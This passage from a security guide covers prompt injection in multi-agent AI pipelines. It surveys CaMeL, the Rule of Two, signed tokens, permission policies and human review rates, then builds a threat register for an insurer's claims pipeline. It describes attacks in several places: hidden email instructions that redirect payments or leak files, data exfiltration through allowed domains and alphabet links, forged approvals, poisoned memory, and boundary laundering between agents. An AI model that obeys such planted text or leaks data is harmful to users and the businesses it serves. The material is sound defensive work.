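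2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It opens the email and tags the text with its source and with the people allowed to read it.
3. The reading model, which has no tools, receives the email and returns an address in a fixed format. The interpreter stores the address with a tag showing that it came from the email. The planning model never sees it.
4. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy. This is a small function that receives the name of the tool, its inputs and their tags, and either allows or refuses the action. Here it could require that confidential questions go only to assessors the firm has approved.

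Now suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to send every candidate's application to a stranger. Only the reading model receives the instruction, and it can't open files or send email. The program has no step that fetches the applications, and nothing in the email can add one.

The hidden text could instead make the reading model return a candidate's address in place of the assessor's. The program would then try to send the questions to that candidate, and only the policy, CaMeL's main addition to the dual LLM pattern, would stop it. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal proofs for a similar case, in which a reading model copies private notes into a reply. The plain dual LLM pattern sends the reply, but an agent with CaMeL's tags refuses. The refusal can leak information if an attacker sees the full text of the blocked request, so an error message should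 name only the tool.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL with newer models in multi-agent systems. When every agent used it, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. They left out CaMeL's data policies, so this result measures only the protection from fixing the plan in advance.

On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the share completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. A CaMeL agent can only follow paths already in its program, so it can't add a step when a search returns something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can. The smaller loss for the stronger models suggests the loss will keep shrinking as models get better at anticipating what they may find.

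The 0.2% was measured on a benchmark's existing attacks, so it deserves no more trust than the early figures for filters. The better evidence for CaMeL is its design, which prevents any wording in the email from adding a step to a finished program. That argument still depends on the interpreter and the policies being correct. Five of CaMeL's ten authors also worked on *The Attacker Moves Second*, which didn't include CaMeL among its twelve targets. It would be valuable for outsiders to attack CaMeL with the same determination.

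### What still gets through

CaMeL's biggest gap is that it doesn't check whether facts are true. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) describes a reading model that takes a recipient's address from a hostile email. The attack can't change the message's subject or body, and the address keeps its untrusted tag. But the tag records only where the address came from, not whether it is correct.

In the claims pipeline, the false invoice in C12 would therefore succeed. The program would read the amount, check it against the repair shop's website and order the payment, as planned. A policy against paying amounts that come from outsiders would block every honest claim along with the fraud. The insurer can use the tags to decide which outside statements to check, but it has to check them against something the claimant didn't write.

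Outsiders can also influence a decision without supplying any of its data. For example, a program might start with the decision set to "pay" and change it to "refer to a handler" if the reading model finds a problem. If a claimant's hidden text makes the model report no problem, the decision stays "pay". It also keeps its trusted tag because the planning model wrote the word, even though the claimant's text prevented the change. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss dependencies of this kind, especially when they involve a branch that the program doesn't take.

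The design doesn't work for tasks in which the untrusted data specify the steps, as *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) points out. If the recruiter says "do whatever the agency's email asks", the planning model can't write the program without reading the email. An agent that accepted such requests would have to take instructions from outsiders, which the design is meant to prevent.

Someone also has to write the policies, and each one checks a single action when the agent attempts it. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such a policy can't easily express a rule about the whole task, such as requiring the agent to close every ticket it opens. Before the program runs, their extension checks it against such rules. It simplifies loops to do this, so it will reject some safe programs.

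### Two quick screens

A team can find its most dangerous agents without building any of these defences. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) lists three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. Willison usually recommends removing external communication, since an agent that can't read private data or outside text is much less useful. This is difficult because almost anything can be used to send data out, including a link or an image that loads from an outside server.

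The trifecta concerns stolen data, but an attacker may want to delete a file or redirect a payment instead. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these as well. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- [A] it processes untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it has access to sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change something or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three properties shouldn't run without supervision, such as a person's approval. An email assistant, for example, could read only messages from trusted senders, work without access to private data, or get approval before writing to anyone new. Meta also allows an agent to change its pair of properties partway through. It might browse the web freely, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it opens internal files.

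The rule is good for a first discussion because a team can apply it to a list of tools in minutes. Meta acknowledges that the rule doesn't cover agents' mistakes or false answers, and that a user may approve a warning without reading it.

### Splitting the properties among agents

When a pipeline has several agents, a team applying the Rule of Two has to count [A] for every agent that receives text derived from outsiders' input. In the recruitment pipeline, the screening agent has [A] and [B], and the scheduling agent has [B] and [C]. A team might conclude that the scheduling agent lacks [A] because it reads only the firm's own summaries. Both agents would then pass, but the confused deputy attack would still work. Those summaries are derived from outsiders' input, so the scheduling agent has all three properties.

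Even running CaMeL in every agent doesn't close this route. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL protection. They asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants over Slack, and planted an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address. The orchestrator and database agent followed their programs. The orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the notification agent, whose planning model treated the whole request as coming from its user and wrote a program with an extra step that emailed the data to the attacker.

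They call this boundary laundering, and it accounted for every attack that still succeeded in their larger test. They also prove that the problem exists in any system where agents call one another as tools, at least one tool returns untrusted data, and an agent can use a tool's result in its next request. In every such system, some user request lets outside text alter another agent's plan. The proof doesn't mean that every request is dangerous, and few of the benchmark's requests seem to have been, given the 0.2%.

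Their remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each request into an instruction, which the receiving agent's planning model reads, and a set of variables, which the planning model can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that contains or depends on a tool's output. Variables keep their tags, which later policies can still use. No attack succeeded in the same tests, and performance on the maintenance tasks fell by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the two strongest models.

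The guarantee covers only agents arranged in a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Agents in the claims pipeline communicate through shared case notes, a form of shared memory, which Peters-Gill and colleagues leave to future work. The insurer could still apply the principle by storing outsiders' statements in separate fields that no agent reads as instructions, but it would have to do its own testing. A further safeguard is to check whether one agent is allowed to ask another for a particular action.

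### What products have adopted

There is little evidence that products separate planning from reading. A NIST notice in the Federal Register (2026) lists "agent design patterns with trusted models" among the measures organisations have begun to use, which shows some adoption but not how much. Mainstream products have more visibly adopted the simpler idea behind the trifecta, by restricting where an agent can send data.

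OpenAI began offering Lockdown Mode to ordinary ChatGPT accounts in June 2026. It limits outgoing network requests but doesn't make the model harder to deceive, so a hostile document can still distort an answer. Willison approves of it because the limits don't depend on a model's judgement. But users have to switch it on, and OpenAI's head of security described it as a tool for people at higher risk who would accept some loss of function.

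Restricting where an agent can send data fails when the list of permitted destinations is too broad. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own file service. Researchers used a hidden instruction to make the assistant upload a user's files to the attacker's account on that service. Google's coding tool Antigravity had a similar list, which by default included a public site where anyone can record incoming requests.

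Under a stricter rule, Claude's chat assistant could open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that were linked from a page it had already opened. A researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded the assistant to spell out the user's name by following the links one at a time, which left the name in the site's records. The same method revealed the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed this by no longer letting the assistant follow links on the pages it opens.

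## Stopping a compromised agent before it acts

CaMeL protects the plan from hostile text. A team can instead leave its agents as they are and have ordinary software check each action just before it happens. Safin and colleagues tested such a check in September 2026 on their pipeline, which has a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor. They measured separately whether an attack defeated the Validator's review and whether it caused a forbidden action.

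### The four-agent experiment

The pipeline worked on a table of 1,000 email headers from the Enron archive, a public collection of one company's internal mail. The Executor could actually change this table, so an attack counted as harmful only if the forbidden action went through. Safin and colleagues wrote 60 tasks, 36 safe and 24 unsafe, and ran each with three random seeds, for 180 trials per condition. One open-weight model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, ran both the Researcher and the Validator, while the Supervisor was ordinary code.

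Before acting, the Executor verified a token, a signed, single-use message showing that the Validator had approved that particular task. It also checked a permission policy, kept outside the agents, to see whether the proposed action was allowed on the data involved.

In the memory-poisoning attack, a compromised routine replaced the Validator and wrote forged approvals into the agents' shared memory. In the other attack, the real Validator stayed in place and a retrieved document contained the forged approval.

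| Attack | Executor's checks | Unsafe tasks executed | Unsafe tasks where the review failed | Safe tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned memory | Off | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Poisoned memory | On | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Forged approval | Off | 0% | 0% | 59.3% |
| Forged approval | On | 0% | 0% | 49.1% |

With poisoned memory, every unsafe task ran when the checks were off and none ran when they were on, even though the Validator was still compromised. The researchers removed the review themselves, so its 100% failure rate isn't a finding. The experiment shows what happens after a reviewing agent has failed completely, but not how easily an outsider could make one fail.

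Only the forged approval had to deceive a model, and it never got an unsafe task approved. But the forgery was conspicuous, with explicit claims about approval, confidence and origin. Safin and colleagues expect that a more plausible forgery could sometimes succeed.

A team that logs only harm that occurred would see the second row of the table as a clean result. In the register for the claims pipeline, a blocked payment should count as evidence that an earlier agent may have failed, and somebody should find out why the agent requested the payment.

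### Signed tokens and permission policies

Safin and colleagues repeated the memory-poisoning attack with each check switched on alone to find out which one stopped the unsafe tasks. The attacker held the signing key. The policy alone stopped every unsafe task, while the token check alone stopped none. They ran this comparison with a single seed, but more seeds would probably not change the result for the token, since anyone who holds the key can produce a valid signature.

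A signature shows who sent a request, but not whether the request is permitted. A threat register that lists "signed messages" as a control should also state who holds the key and what each signer may request. Signatures still prevent an attacker without the key from forging an approval or reusing an old one, though Safin and colleagues didn't test that case.

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, did test it, on six agents that analyse financial documents. Signing the messages between agents and recording who had contributed to each cut the success rate of attacks through those messages from 31% to 2.8%. This drop is hard to reconcile with one of the attacks they describe, in which a compromised agent puts hostile instructions into output that it would sign as usual. Signing made no difference to attacks that arrived through tools, which still succeeded 43% of the time.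 Limiting each agent to the tools for its role, with rules enforced outside the model, stopped every attempt to gain extra privileges. They used models from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but the result for tool limits agrees with Safin and colleagues' result for the policy.

A system that checks its policy before signing can treat the signature as permission to act. *AgentCap* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) keeps the signing key in a policy engine outside the model, and the engine issues a token only for a request that passes the check. In the paper's banking example, a payment token lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. An agent can delegate its authority to another agent, but only for the same action and resource, and with no more time or uses than it has itself. The design assumes that nobody steals the key.

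The policy also has to be specific enough. Safin and colleagues' policy considered only the type of action and the data it would touch. Such a rule wouldn't stop the redirected payment in C1, because the payment agent is allowed to make payments and only the account is wrong. AgentCap can also check where the recipient's details came from and block a recipient who appears only in untrusted text. With GPT-5.4, no attack succeeded against AgentCap on two standard benchmarks, although Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran each test once and used the benchmarks' existing attacks. They acknowledge that AgentCap can't make up for a policy that permits too much or trusts the wrong source.

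Safin and colleagues' experiment leaves out the problem of writing a good policy. In most runs, the policy was a copy of the labels they used to grade the results, so the absence of unsafe actions shows only that the Executor enforced the policy it was given. They also wrote a second policy, a short list of which actions may touch which data, without using the labels. It agreed with the labels on all 60 tasks and also let no unsafe task through. But the same group wrote the tasks, the labels and both policies, so close agreement isn't surprising. An insurer has no such labels to copy, and its policy will wrongly permit some payments and wrongly refuse others.

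Single-use tokens can also fail without an attacker. In *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) describe an agent with approval for one transfer of $500. The transfer succeeds but the confirmation gets lost, so the agent asks again, receives a new token for the same approval and sends the money a second time, even though it has used each token only once. The remedy is a permanent record of each approval and how often the agent has used it, plus a fixed reference number that lets the bank recognise a retry. A plain server-side ledger with the same records worked as well as Xu and colleagues' own signed format, so the insurer could keep this record in its payment system. The double payment belongs under C11 in the claims list.

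### When a defence blocks legitimate work

The forged approval caused no unsafe action, but it made the Validator reject about half of the legitimate tasks. The Validator rejected 64 of 108 safe trials with the Executor's checks off and 53 with them on. The checks can't explain the improvement, since they can only stop actions that the Validator has already approved. The difference comes from variation in the model's judgement, and the 95% confidence interval for the lower rejection rate runs from 28% to 70%. An outsider who can't get a harmful action through could still disrupt the work by planting forged approvals.

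Safin and colleagues then added an Observer between the Researcher and the Validator. The Observer is another call to the same model, with instructions to remove any claim that somebody has already approved the task. It reduced the share of legitimate tasks blocked from 49.1% to 7.4% (8 of 108), but the share of unsafe tasks approved rose from zero to 4.2% (3 of 72). Their explanation is that the Validator had been rejecting tasks because of the suspicious text, and that once this text was removed, it judged the tasks themselves and made a few mistakes.

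The Executor's checks stopped all three. A team that added the Observer without a permission policy would probably have let through 45 more legitimate tasks, but also three harmful actions. Whether that is acceptable depends on the actions, but a report that gave only the fall in false blocking would omit them. The Observer's results also depend on how obvious the forgery was. On prepared examples, it identified every forged approval and removed nothing from clean text, but it is unlikely to do as well against someone who has practised on it.

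Other defences have reduced agents' normal performance far more. *ACIArena* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a safety-checking agent called AGrail on MetaGPT, a system whose agents write software together. AGrail cut the success rate of hijackings from 79% to 12%, but the share of programming tasks that MetaGPT completed when not under attack fell from 58% to 7%.

Small error rates also add up along a pipeline. Paul and Nandy's filter between agents wrongly flags 2.3% of harmless messages. Their typical job involves 15 messages, so if the errors are independent, the chance that the filter flags at least one message in an honest job is

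$$1 - (1 - 0.023)^{15} \approx 0.29.$$

An insurer that sent every flagged claim to a handler would then be reviewing nearly a third of its honest claims by hand.

Automatic penalties can let an attacker shut down an agent that others depend on. AgentCap gives each agent a trust score, which starts at 0.8 and loses 30% of its value with every refused request. After three refusals in a row, the score is $0.8 \times 0.7^3 \approx 0.27$, below the threshold of 0.3 at which the system withdraws all the agent's permissions. This limits the damage from a compromised agent. But if an insurer used this system, a claimant who could make the payment agent request three forbidden payments in a row would also stop it from paying anyone else. The insurer could avoid this by suspending the claim that caused the refusals, rather than the agent.

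### How injection spreads between agents

Safin and colleagues imposed the memory-poisoning compromise themselves, so evidence of how readily one agent passes a deception to the next has to come from other studies. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested this in two widely used coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. They asked each tool questions about a store of files that contained forged records alongside the genuine one. The strong model in charge either read the files itself or delegated the reading to a cheaper model.

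In Claude Code, the strong model accepted the false answer once in 180 trials when it read the files itself, and 75 times when it relied on the cheaper model's report. In Codex, with a different forgery, the count rose from 0 to 44. Delegating to an equally strong model caused almost no errors (0 and 1), so the main cause was having a weaker model read the files. The forged records lacked a filing mark that every genuine record had. In Claude Code, the strong model always detected this when it opened the files, but the cheaper model reported it in only 96 of 180 trials.

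Wang and Mannby designed the forgeries so that a careful reader could detect them, but one kind fooled Codex's strong model in 172 of 180 trials without any delegation. Plain hostile instructions failed everywhere the researchers tried them. Their result therefore applies more to false records, as in C12, than to the hidden commands in C1.

In a separate simulation, five models received a report from a worker that an attacker had misled. The models repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 cases. When they also received the original source, they made no errors.

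Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, agree with Wang and Mannby that an agent corrects an earlier agent's error much better when it can see the evidence, although their results seem to contradict each other because the influence faded in Hsu, Ku and Chen's experiment. Chains of three agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in recall votes. Ten slanted comments moved the first agent's opinion by 0.171 on a scale from −1 to +1. By the third agent, which hadn't seen the comments, the shift was 0.078, or 54% smaller. Every agent had the full official evidence and could compare the opinion it received with its own reading, whereas Wang and Mannby's models had only the report until they received the source.

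Hsu and colleagues also found that most of the influence came from the written reasons. When agents passed on only a score and a confidence level, the average drift in later agents fell from 0.097 to 0.021. The reasons repeated a claim from the comments only 4.9% of the time, so a reviewer who searched the messages for the planted claims would have missed most of the effect.

How far an attack spreads depends on more than the number of agents and the connections between them. An and colleagues ran 1,356 test cases on six multi-agent systems and found that changing the agents' roles could make a nearly certain attack ineffective, even with the same connections. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead each agent to pass them on, and called the risk "real but currently limited". Harmful ideas spread less well than harmless ones, and some models resisted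 them completely. A short warning in an agent's instructions gave almost total protection, even against new messages developed to overcome it. The warning is worth adding because it takes almost no effort, but it shouldn't by itself lower a threat's rating, since prompt-based defences have failed against stronger adaptive attacks.

The assessor agent in the claims pipeline never sees the invoice, so it is in the same position as Wang and Mannby's models that were not given the source. Giving it the invoice would help it notice what the intake agent's summary left out, but any hidden instruction in the invoice would then reach it directly instead of having to pass through the summary. That may be a reasonable tradeoff if a permission policy checks the payment afterwards, but not otherwise.

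## Choosing mitigations and accepting risks for the claims pipeline

The assessor agent can safely read the original invoice only if something checks the payment afterwards, so the insurer must choose its controls together. It first rates the twelve threats to the current pipeline using NIST's five levels. These ratings and all other figures about the insurer are invented. The insurer receives 2,000 small claims a month, ten of them hostile, and another 150 claims for more than €1,000.

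C2, the leak of other claimants' files by email, has a moderate overall likelihood, as the similar leak in the recruitment pipeline did. But its impact is very high because the shared login can open every file the insurer holds, so the risk is high. C1 (redirected payments) and C7 (a compromised package) are also high risks, and C6 (the shared login) is very high. The other eight are moderate.

The eight ratings are equal, so the team can't use them to decide where to start. A better approach is to look for controls that lower several ratings at once and keep working after an attacker has deceived a model.

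### A program between the agents and the bank

The NCSC's earlier post *Exercise caution building off LLMs* recommends designing a system so that its owner is happy with the worst case of anything the application is allowed to do. David C, also of the NCSC, passes on a rule for achieving this from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, which is that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. A claimant can submit a claim but can't order a bank transfer, so an agent that has read a claimant's email shouldn't be able to order one either.

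The insurer therefore puts a small piece of ordinary software, the payment service, between the payment agent and the bank. The service holds the bank login, and the agent can send it only a claim number and an amount. The service looks up the account in the policy database, or in a list of repair shops whose details staff have confirmed by phone. For sums above €1,000, it checks the handlers' own system for an approval. It also recalculates the cover and the deductible, keeps a record of what it has paid on each claim, and writes a log entry before it sends any money.

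A claimant can still deceive the payment agent, but the agent can no longer specify a different account (C1) or confirm that a payment was approved (C5). The service also rejects double payments and many miscalculated ones (C11), makes no payment without a record (C10), and limits the payment on each false invoice to €1,000 (C12).

In the first version of the pipeline, the €1,000 limit existed only in the agent's instructions. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* advises against this and says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The directorate wrote the guidance with the cyber security agencies of Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and they published it in May 2026.

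A bug in a control that mitigates five threats can reopen all five. The Five Eyes guidance recommends overlapping controls for this reason. The insurer gets some overlap by setting a daily limit at the bank, where a fault in the payment service can't raise it.

Two similar gates control the other outbound channels. A mail gateway fills in fixed templates and sends them, without attachments, only to the addresses recorded on the claim. A web proxy opens only the sites of shops in the official business register. The research agent receives only the shop's name and the type of repair, so it has no claimant details to leak, even through its choice of links. The proxy also makes C12 harder, because a fraudster who supplies both the invoice and the website has to register a business first.

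### Removing the search of old claims

C4, the poisoned case note, depends on the assessor agent searching closed claims for precedents. OWASP lists nearly twenty measures against poisoned memory, including scanning new entries, recording their sources, having several agents validate them, and keeping snapshots so that the team can roll back. Most of the measures require someone or something to recognise a false entry, which is hard here because a false note about deductibles looks much like a true one.

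The insurer avoids the risk by removing the search. The claims database blocks the agents' access to closed claims, and the head of claims writes down the rules that the precedents used to supply, in a document that agents can read but not change. The insurer loses some consistency in unusual cases, which now go to a handler. In return, a note on one claim can't reach another claim, and a deceived agent can't email old files because it can't open them. For whole tasks, the Five Eyes guidance similarly suggests that an organisation consider dropping a low-value process before giving it to an agent.

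### The completed register

The register has too many columns for one table, so the first table gives the ratings. Each arrow points from the rating before controls to the rating after controls.

| Threat | Chance that it starts | Chance of harm | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 Redirected payment | High | High → low | High → low | High → low |
| C2 Other claimants' data sent by email | Moderate | High → low | Very high → low | High → low |
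| C3 Data leaked through web requests | Low | High → low | High → low | Moderate → low |
| C4 Poisoned case notes | Moderate | High → none | High → none | Moderate → none |
| C5 Forged approval | Moderate | High → very low | High → high | Moderate → low |
| C6 Over-broad shared credential | Moderate | Very high → low | Very high → moderate | Very high → low |
| C7 Compromised tool or package | Moderate | High → moderate | Very high → high | High → moderate |
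| C8 Misled handler | High | High → moderate | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → moderate |
| C9 Exhausted budget | Moderate | High → low | Moderate → low | Moderate → low |
| C10 Missing logs | Moderate | High → low | Moderate → moderate | Moderate → low |
| C11 Wrong payment with no attacker | Very high | Moderate → low | Moderate → low | Moderate → low |
| C12 False facts without instructions | Very high | Moderate → low | Moderate → low | Moderate → low |

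The other half of the register records what the insurer does about each threat and who answers for it.

| Threat | Mitigation | What enforces it | Owner | Test | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Money goes only to registered or confirmed accounts, with a daily limit for new ones | Payment service | Head of payments | Order a payment to an unknown account | Mitigate |
| C2 | Fixed templates, no attachments, access to one claim at a time | Mail gateway, claims database | Data protection officer | Request another claim's file, then email a stranger | Mitigate |
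| C3 | The research agent gets no personal details and opens only registered shops' sites | Web proxy | Head of IT security | Request an unlisted address with claim details in it | Mitigate |
| C4 | No search of closed claims | Claims database | Head of claims | Request a closed claim's notes | Avoid |
| C5 | Approvals come only from the handlers' system | Payment service | Head of payments | Put a false approval in the notes and order the payment | Mitigate |
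| C6 | A separate, short-lived login for each agent | Login service | Head of IT security | Order a payment with the research agent's login | Mitigate |
| C7 | Fixed package versions, a three-day wait, no network access for text extraction | Build system, container | Head of engineering | Offer the build a new release, then call an outside server from the container | Mitigate, accept the rest for three months |
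| C8 | The handler sees the original invoice and enters the amount | Approval screen | Head of claims | Mix known false claims into the handlers' queue | Mitigate, accept the rest for three months |
| C9 | Limits on pages per email and spending per sender | Mail gateway, budget counter | Head of engineering | Send an attachment of 5,000 pages | Mitigate |
| C10 | No action without a log entry, and no agent can edit the log | Payment service, mail gateway | Head of IT security | Switch off the log store and order a payment | Mitigate |
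| C11 | Recalculated amounts, a record of payments, refusals go to a handler | Payment service | Head of claims | Rerun old claims with known answers, then repeat a payment order | Mitigate |
| C12 | Shops must be in the business register, and each policy gets one automatic payment a year, up to €1,000 | Web proxy, payment service | Head of claims | Submit false invoices, revised after each refusal | Accept |

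In most of these tests, an engineer bypasses the model and sends the order that a deceived agent would send, so the result holds for any wording an attacker might use. C8, C11 and C12 depend on the judgement of a person or a model, so their tests need realistic cases and their ratings deserve less confidence.

C7 stays at moderate because a malicious release could go undetected for more than three days. C8 also stays at moderate, since the evidence on human reviewers doesn't justify a lower rating.

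### Accepting the false invoices

None of these controls can recognise every invented repair. Suppose the team submits false invoices to a test copy of the pipeline, and the pipeline pays 5% of them. With ten hostile claims a month and a limit of €1,000 each, the expected monthly loss in euros is at most

$$10 \times 0.05 \times 1{,}000 = 500.$$

A handler could instead review every small claim by hand. At €4 a claim, this would cost €8,000 a month. If the review caught every fraud, it would pay for itself only when the success rate $s$ reached the break-even point:

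$$10 \times s \times 1{,}000 = 8{,}000, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.8.$$

At 5%, the insurer is far below that point and should accept the risk. But the decision depends on both the success rate and the number of hostile claims, and either can rise.

| Hostile claims a month | Success rate | Expected loss | Gain from a review that catches everything | Gain from a review that catches half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
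| 10 | 5% | €500 | −€7,500 | −€7,750 |
| 10 | 80% | €8,000 | €0 | −€4,000 |
| 10 | 90% | €9,000 | €1,000 | −€3,500 |
| 160 | 5% | €8,000 | €0 | −€4,000 |
| 50 | 40% | €20,000 | €12,000 | €2,000 |

An adaptive attacker could cause such a rise, as Nasr and colleagues' tests of prompt injection defences showed. A dishonest claimant can also tell whether an attempt worked, because the insurer either pays or doesn't. Someone who finds a kind of invoice that works may reuse it or tell others, so the success rate and the number of attempts are likely to rise together, as in the last row. The limit of one automatic payment a year slows this, since every further success needs another policy.

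The insurer can also spend less by reviewing only some of the claims. Suppose that 200 of the 2,000 claims name a shop it has never paid before, and that all ten hostile claims are among them. Reviewing only those 200 costs €800 a month and lowers the break-even success rate from 80% to 8%, which is uncomfortably close to 5%. Accepting the risk is still right, but the warning level needs to be 8%. A team that compared only reviewing every claim with reviewing none would have set it at 80%.

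A small test can't reliably distinguish a 5% rate of paying false invoices from an 8% rate. If the pipeline pays 5 of 100 false invoices, the 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 11%. If it pays 20 of 400, the interval runs from about 3% to just under 8%. Because the invoices go to a test copy of the pipeline, using 400 instead of 100 adds little expense.

The insurer can't rely on its own loss records for this estimate, because successful frauds go unnoticed at the time. Even with perfect records, ten attempts a month, each with a 5% chance of success, would produce no loss in about 60% of months ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$), so a month without losses is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

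### How much a human reviewer catches

These sums assume the insurer can choose the reviewer's catch rate, but studies of people who approve agents' actions have found low rates. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers using its coding agent. Once in each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of an ordinary approval request. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands.

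Anthropic was promoting that check, and the testers had little to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. However, Anthropic's figures from real use support the same conclusion. Users approve 97% of requests to run a command but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but they evidently read them.

People did better in the study reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Those who decided on each action separately blocked 59.6% of the excess actions, spending about eight seconds on each decision. Some of the excess actions were harmless or even welcome, such as calling the airport to confirm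 a flight, so this figure probably understates how well people stop actions they consider harmful.

Another group in Yan's study could write standing rules to settle decisions in advance. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two thirds of the excess actions that the assistant asked about. Yet they felt as much in control as the others. This is a good reason for the insurer to put firm limits in the payment service rather than leave handlers to write their own rules.

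Neither study involved invoices, and a trained handler may well catch more. But with ten hostile claims a month, even if every fraud succeeded without review, the review would save €5,960 at a catch rate of 59.6% and €1,360 at 13.6%. Both are less than the €8,000 the review costs.

Sending more actions to a reviewer can also make each review less reliable. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who judges the first 25 cases perfectly and then becomes steadily less reliable. In the simulation, 57% of dangerous actions got through when the system sent every action to the reviewer, compared with 42% when it sent only 64% of actions. As Turan says, this pattern follows from the assumption about fatigue. The percentages are high because the cases were deliberately difficult. Still, the assumption agrees with Anthropic's finding that people refuse less as a session goes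 on, and with interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), in which software practitioners described clicking through familiar requests and skipping review under time pressure.

An attacker can exploit this. In the same simulation, a malicious request that followed 50 harmless ones was approved 40% of the time. A fraudster could send the insurer a batch of ordinary large claims before the false one, or wait for a hailstorm to produce them.

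Keeping the number of reviews low is therefore part of the control. The 150 claims above €1,000 give the handlers about seven reviews a working day, plus the refusals that C11 sends them. Reviewing the 2,000 small claims as well would add about 95 a day.

Handlers also need the right information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that the information a person needs may lie outside the action. For example, a handler reviewing a claim of €4,200 needs the information in the invoice.

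OWASP's recommendation to use AI-written summaries to help reviewers decide faster is poor advice for C8, because the summary is how the claimant's wording reaches the handler. OWASP's own fraud example shows the danger. An assistant replaces a supplier's bank details with an attacker's, and the user makes the transfer because they trust the assistant.

The claims handler therefore sees the invoice itself and types in the amount, which the payment service compares with the assessor agent's figure. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a comparable option on Amazon's agent platform, where a person can change an action's details or add information before it goes ahead. Typing the amount takes a few seconds and makes it hard to approve a claim without opening the invoice, but it doesn't help if the invoice is a good forgery.

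The head of claims also has to monitor the reviews. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests checking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same, rotating reviewers between tasks, and not assigning reviews to anyone who benefits from an approval. An insurer that paid handlers a bonus for closing claims quickly would go against the last suggestion. The known false claims in the queue are the best evidence for C8's next rating because they measure the catch rate directly.

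### A loss without a cap

The reasoning that justifies accepting C12 would be dangerous for C2. Suppose that a filter on incoming email is so good that only 1% of attempts to extract other people's files succeed. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 200 succeeds is

$$1 - 0.99^{200} \approx 0.87.$$

At ten attempts a month, the insurer would face 200 attempts in 20 months. For C12, the same numbers would mean two false invoices and a loss of no more than €2,000. For C2 in the original pipeline, one successful attempt could release every file the shared login can open. If that were 24,000 files and each cost the insurer €50 in letters, advice and claims for damages, the bill would be €1.2 million.

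A filter ten times better would still leave an 18% chance of that leak ($1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$). Limiting access to one claim at a time may not prevent any attacks, but a successful attack would expose only one claimant's details. Two such leaks in 20 months would be serious for the people concerned and would need reporting, but the insurer could plan for them. The insurer should limit the possible loss before asking anyone to accept the risk.

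Real attempts aren't independent, because an attacker learns from failures. David C points out that failures also help the defender, since failed tool calls may reveal an attack while the attacker is still refining it. The insurer should therefore suspend a claim after several refused requests and have somebody read the emails that led to them.

### The acceptance statement

The head of claims signs for C12, because the losses come out of that department's budget. A statement could read as follows.

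| Item | Text |
|---|---|
| Risk | C12: the pipeline pays a claim for damage or repairs that the claimant invented |
| Scope | Motor claims up to €1,000 that the pipeline pays without a handler, using the model version, tools and permissions in the flow table of 1 December 2026 |
| Outside the scope | Larger claims, other kinds of insurance, and threats C1 to C11 |
| Controls relied on | The €1,000 limit, one automatic payment per policy a year, and the business register check |
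| Remaining risk | About €500 a month, or €10,000 if all ten expected hostile claims succeeded |
| Reason | Reviewing every small claim would cost €8,000 a month, and reviewing those from new shops €800 |
| Evidence | 400 false invoices, of which the pipeline paid 20 |
| Accepted by | Head of claims, 7 December 2026 |
| Expires | 7 June 2027 |
| Reopens early if | The model, a tool, a permission or the €1,000 limit changes; more than 8% of test invoices succeed; the insurer confirms three false invoices from one month; or one of the controls fails |
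| If it lapses | The pipeline holds all payments involving new shops until a handler has reviewed them |

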